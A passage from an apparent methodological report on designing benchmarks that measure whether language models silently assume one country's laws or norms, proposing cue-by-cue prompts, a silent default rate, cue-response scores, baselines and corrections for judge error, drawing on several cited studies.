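The test maker also has to list the missing facts. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the shortest list that leaves only one answer, with each fact settling a different point. If the daughter wants to know what a court would order, an Indian version of her question needs a place and the family's religion, while an English version needs only her father's domicile.

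The set should also include questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as the boiling point of water at sea level, to catch models that add caveats to everything. Other questions should involve pluralism, like the one about the Muslim family's inheritance in London. The answer key for these questions needs two correct answers, and no added fact should reduce them to one.

### Adding one fact at a time

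The worker's message can go to the model in five versions, all in Spanish:

| Version | What she adds | What the answer can show |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | Nothing | Which country the model assumes from the language |
| Hint | "I earned €1,600 a month." | Whether it uses indirect evidence |
| Connecting factor | "I work from home in Madrid." | Whether it applies the law of the place of work |
| Competing fact | "I work from home in Madrid for a company in Mexico City." | Whether a second country distracts it |
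| Framework named | "What is the deadline under Spanish law?" | Whether it knows the rule |

If the model gets the last version wrong, it hasn't learned the rule, and its other mistakes are little evidence of how it chooses between rules. If it gets the last version right but gives Mexico's deadline to a worker in Madrid, it has learned the Spanish rule but failed to choose it. This check matters most where a model's knowledge is patchy. Even the best model in Elmahjub and colleagues' test of Islamic law got about a third of it wrong, so ignorance could easily be mistaken for a preference between schools.

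A model can also fail to apply a rule it knows, even when it has the relevant fact. Yadav and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 how much an investor would receive from selling a fund. The investor lived outside India, so the fund had to withhold tax. GPT-4.1 could state the 30% withholding rate when asked, but it quoted the amount before tax in all ten runs. When the question asked for the amount after tax, it applied the rate in all ten.

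The nearest precedent for the cue-by-cue design is the work of Veselovsky and colleagues, who added sentences such as "I live in Turkey" to questions. Their main measure compares an English question that states the country with a local-language question that doesn't, so both the language and the cue change. Changing only the added sentence would separate the cue's effect from that of the language.

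They also found that a single local word, such as the name of a dish, a currency or a city, greatly narrowed the gap. This helps when the word is good evidence of where someone lives, but it could mislead the model when it isn't, so a test should include decoys. For example, the worker in Madrid could mention that her boss fired her over a plate of tacos, and her deadline would still be 20 working days.

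### Open answers and forced choices

The test needs open answers to measure disclosure and forced choices to reveal a hidden preference. Researchers should report the two results separately. In Wang and Suresh's study, demanding a single best response tripled the share of English answers that used American rules, so averaging the results with and without that demand would not accurately describe either case.

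A strong criticism of forced choice comes from research on political opinions. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined a popular questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose from four degrees of agreement, with no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they found had forced models to pick one of the four. When Röttger and colleagues didn't force a choice, all ten models they tested often failed to pick one. In a sample of 100 such replies, 63 gave arguments for both sides. They conclude that if a model takes a side only when forced, its choice is poor evidence of its values.

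They then had two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, write their opinions as blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed in the written one. Mistral did the same on 23. No statement showed the reverse pattern, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement. The written version also required a clear stance, so freedom to hedge can't explain the difference.

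*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends questionnaires as a consistent and practical way to compare many models, but accepts that they miss the richness of open answers. It cites evidence that models lean in the same direction across different questionnaires. That is a fair argument for using questionnaires to rank models, but it doesn't answer the main objection, because questionnaires can agree with each other and still fail to predict what a model writes for a user.

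A missing neutral option can also create an apparent preference. An earlier study had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued those lives unequally. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale that included that option.

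Forced-choice results are still useful for studying defaults, because some operators require one short answer and their users will see whichever one the model gives. A good test would add a second version of each forced question with the option "it depends on the country". A model that chooses this option has detected that the question leaves the country open, and its forced answer shows only which norm it picks when it has to pick one.

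### The silent default rate

Let *s* be the share of all answers that commit to a framework *f*, and let *d* be the share of those that disclose it. Then:

Silent default rate for *f* = *s*(1 − *d*)

Suppose a model gives 200 open answers to questions with no cue. Ninety use American law, and 30 of those identify it as American. The share using American law, *s*, is 90/200 = 0.45, and the share of those that identify it, *d*, is 30/90 = 1/3. The silent default rate is *s*(1 − *d*) = 0.45 × 2/3 = 0.30, or 60 of the 200 answers.

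Researchers should publish *s* and *d* as well, because very different models can score 30%. One could use American law in every answer and disclose it 70% of the time, while another could use it in 30% of answers without ever disclosing it. Better labelling would fix the lack of disclosure in both, but the first model would still use American law in every answer.

The total rate is the sum of the rates for all frameworks. If another 20 of the 200 answers use British law and 12 of them don't say so, adding those 12 to the 60 silent American answers gives 72 out of 200, or 36%. Vague warnings need a separate column. If 20 of the 60 silent American answers add that "rules vary", a lenient scorer who counts these as disclosure would report an American rate of 20% instead of 30%.

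*WildSEEK*'s failure rate measures roughly what the lenient version would, but only for American rules. Yadav and colleagues' measure is closer to the strict version, though it covers financial products rather than laws. They asked eleven models questions that didn't specify which plan an investor held, or whether the money was invested all at once or monthly. In 149 (21%) of the 713 answers that gave a figure, the model neither stated its assumption nor asked about the missing detail. Five of the models produced 140 of those 149 answers, so a pooled rate can hide very large differences between models.

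A model can bring its silent default rate to zero by never answering, so the test must also count needless questions. Dutta and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with a simulated user who had one meaning in mind, corrected wrong assumptions and answered relevant questions. On ambiguous general-knowledge questions, the model made an average of 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation. Telling it to ask about ambiguities cut this to 0.28, but repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83 per conversation, the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2, and accuracy fell slightly.

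Their count doesn't distinguish assumptions the model states from those it leaves unstated, so it works well alongside the silent default rate but can't replace it.

### Does the answer follow the facts?

The second score uses the cue-by-cue versions. Let *r*₀ be the share of answers that give the right framework's rule correctly with no cue, *r*_c the share with a connecting factor, and *r*_n the share with the framework named. Then:

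Cue response = (*r*_c − *r*₀) / (*r*_n − *r*₀)

Suppose the model gives Spain's deadline in 20% of answers with no cue, 65% when the worker says she works in Madrid, and 95% when she names Spanish law. Its cue response is (65 − 20)/(95 − 20) = 0.60, so mentioning Madrid raised the rate 60% as much as naming the law did. If naming the law barely raises the rate, the denominator is close to zero and the score is meaningless. The researcher should then report that the model can't produce the rule even when the law is named, or that it already applied the right law without a cue.

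Okite and colleagues' published figures for *LUCid* already allow this calculation. The cue response ranged from about 0.70 for the weakest model to 0.95 for the strongest. Their cue was a detail in an old conversation, which is harder to use than a sentence in the question.

The test should calculate the effect of the competing fact separately. A model that scores 0.60 when the worker mentions Madrid and 0.20 when she also mentions Mexico City is probably reacting to place names regardless of which one is relevant.

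### How much is too much?

Researchers need a baseline to say that a model uses American law too often, but not to say that an answer hides its framework. In Wang and Suresh's data, whether American law is overused depends heavily on the baseline. Their percentages imply that, when the prompt demanded a single best response, 383 of the 420 English answers used one country's rules, and 313 of these (82%) used American rules.

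| Baseline | Expected American share | Verdict on 82% |
|---|---|---|
| Even split among the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, Ireland and New Zealand | 17% | Nearly five times too high |
| All English speakers | Roughly 20% | About four times too high |
| Native English speakers | Roughly 65% | Somewhat too high |
| Users of a chatbot on an Ohio county's website | Nearly 100% | Too low |
| Choice-of-law rule | None, since the prompts contain no connecting factor | Every selection lacks support |

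The same answers can therefore look like a severe bias, a mild one, or a failure to assume American law often enough.

An even split makes sense when the frameworks have equal standing. Abdelaal and colleagues used one for the four Sunni schools, and *CCD-Bench* did the same for its ten cultural clusters. An even split across countries is arbitrary because someone has to choose which countries to include. Adding India and Nigeria to the six in the table would lower each country's expected share to 12.5%.

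Population shares avoid that decision, but they depend on whether second-language speakers count. They also describe speakers, who may be very different from a chatbot's users. The likely users are the best baseline for predicting how often a default will be wrong, though usually only the developer or the operator knows who they are.

A choice-of-law rule works best when the question includes facts. For the worker in Madrid, it gives one right answer, which the cue response requires. Courts in different countries use different choice-of-law rules, so the test has to state which country's rule it uses. None of these baselines fits ethical theories well, because neither a theory's popularity nor an even split between theories shows how often a model should reason from a given theory.

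When the mix of users is known, it is more useful to report the share of them that a silent default misleads. If 30% of answers silently use American law, 40% of users live outside the United States, and the model answers both groups alike, about 12% of conversations give the user another country's rules without warning.

### Changing the user and keeping the answer

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, in *Contextualized Evaluations*, exposed defaults without an answer key. They added context to questions as pairs of follow-up questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the model might ask "Do you have hypertension?" and the user might answer "Yes". Language models wrote these pairs for 1,881 questions from existing tests. In a human check of 154 of them, a majority of annotators rated about 76% of the follow-up questions important and about 90% of the sets of possible answers realistic.

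A test can give context about the user to the answering model, the judge, both or neither. To find defaults, Malaviya and colleagues gave it only to the judge. GPT-4o answered a question with no information about the user, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how relevant that answer would be to different people. Because the answer stayed the same, any difference in the ratings had to come from the description of the user. GPT-4o's answers seemed to best suit people in Western cultures, people with higher incomes, and young and middle-aged adults.

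The reliability of the ratings depends on the judge. The judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income, on 25 questions each, so the finding about income is weak.

Malaviya and colleagues also found that context could reverse a comparison between models. Without context, the model judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39%. When only the judges received the context, they preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46%, although the answers were the same. Human judges switched to GPT-4o only when the answering models had also seen the context and could adapt to it.

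The method suits questions with no single correct answer, such as how to divide family responsibilities. It is less good at detecting whether an answer states its assumption, because an answer about American law has little relevance for a reader in Germany whether or not it begins "Under US law".

Later tests have made the idea more exact. Wang and Suresh, who cite it, had people label which country each answer assumed. Yadav and colleagues, who also cite it, calculated the correct figure for every reading of a question, so code could check which reading an answer had used. Dutta and colleagues let their simulated user reveal a fact only when the model asked about it or got it wrong. They also tested every meaning of each question, so a model couldn't do well just because its default matched what the simulated user meant.

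### Wording, translation and hidden instructions

Small changes to a prompt can create differences as large as those a test is meant to measure. Khan and colleagues gave five models questions from international opinion surveys, then reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries' human answers. Reversing the options could therefore change which country a model seems to match.

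Röttger and colleagues found a similar result with ten versions of the sentence that introduced each statement, such as "What is your opinion" and "What is your view". Across these versions, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 14. The models in both studies are old, and newer ones may be more consistent. Test builders can check this by having several people write each question independently. A gap between two languages or countries should count only if it is clearly larger than the gap between rewordings.

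The order of supplied material also matters. When Yadav and colleagues gave models a table of returns for two plans, 130 of the 145 answers that showed both plans began with the plan in the first column. A test that supplies extracts from several countries' laws should shuffle the extracts.

Translation can add or remove a cue about which norms apply. Mor-Lan and colleagues told their translators to render "parliament" into Hebrew with the general word, not as "Knesset", which means Israel's parliament. The general word leaves the country unspecified, but a strict translation can sound unlike anything a real user would type. Testing both a strict version and a natural one would show whether the wording changes the model's answers.

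Wang and Suresh made no causal claim about language, partly because companies may have given the models hidden instructions. But they ran three of their seven models on their own machines, where a company's online service couldn't insert such instructions. Those three showed the same effect of language as the others, so hidden instructions can't be the whole explanation. Including some local models is an easy safeguard for any test of this kind.

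Researchers have so many choices of wording, format and baseline that they could find a version of the test to support almost any conclusion. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the plan in advance, as many social scientists do. They also found that a model's position on one or two cultural dimensions predicted its overall cultural grouping little better than chance. Researchers should therefore report results for employment law, inheritance and table manners separately. Röttger and colleagues likewise advise limiting each claim to the setting tested.

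### Judges that share the default

A model judge that assumes American law may not flag what an American answer leaves out. Yadav and colleagues found a related weakness that doesn't depend on nationality when they asked GPT-6.1 Sol to judge answers to vague questions, giving it the data and an explanation of each field. It caught every answer that mislabeled a figure, but passed 42 of the 52 that had silently chosen one of several valid readings. Those answers do respond to the question as asked, so checking only for errors would not rule them out.

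Yadav and colleagues suggest requiring answers to state their interpretation, or giving the judge a reference answer for every reading, though they tested neither. A test could combine the two by having the judge first identify which framework's reference answer matches the reply, then quote the words in the reply that name the framework. If the judge finds none, the default is silent. A person can check a quotation much faster than an overall verdict.

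Comparing two judges is a weaker safeguard. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their scoring with GPT-5-mini in place of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the two sets of American-bias scores correlated at 0.99. The result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one judge, but both judges could miss the same defaults. A better check is to give the judge matched answers that silently use American, British and Indian law, and see whether it flags all three equally often. Some of the human labellers should also come from outside the framework suspected of being the default.

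Researchers can then use the judge's error rates to correct the final score. On 222 hand-labelled answers covering several kinds of failure, 87% of the failures *WildSEEK*'s judge reported were real (its precision), and it found 75% of the real ones (its recall). If a judge with the same precision and recall reported 60 silent defaults in 200 answers, about 52 would be real, and the true total would be about 52/0.75, or 70. The silent default rate would then be 35% instead of 30%. This correction is approximate because precision changes with how common the failure is.

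### Two hundred answers from twenty questions

Answers to the same question resemble each other, as do answers from the same model. Suppose the 200 answers in the worked example came from 20 questions asked ten times each. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval around a rate of 30% would run from about 24% to 36%. If answers to the same question correlate at 0.5, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 36 independent answers and an interval from about 15% to 45%. Asking 200 different questions once each would cost the same to run and give a much more precise result, though writing the answer key would take ten times as long.

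Wang and Suresh handled this problem well. They checked that every model showed the effect of language, and they calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling whole models and whole questions, keeping all of each one's answers. They also recalculated the results with one model left out at a time. When a single response was required, the rate at which the four models from American developers used Chinese rules differed by 58 percentage points between Chinese and English prompts. Leaving out one of these models could lower that gap to 49 points or raise it to 77.
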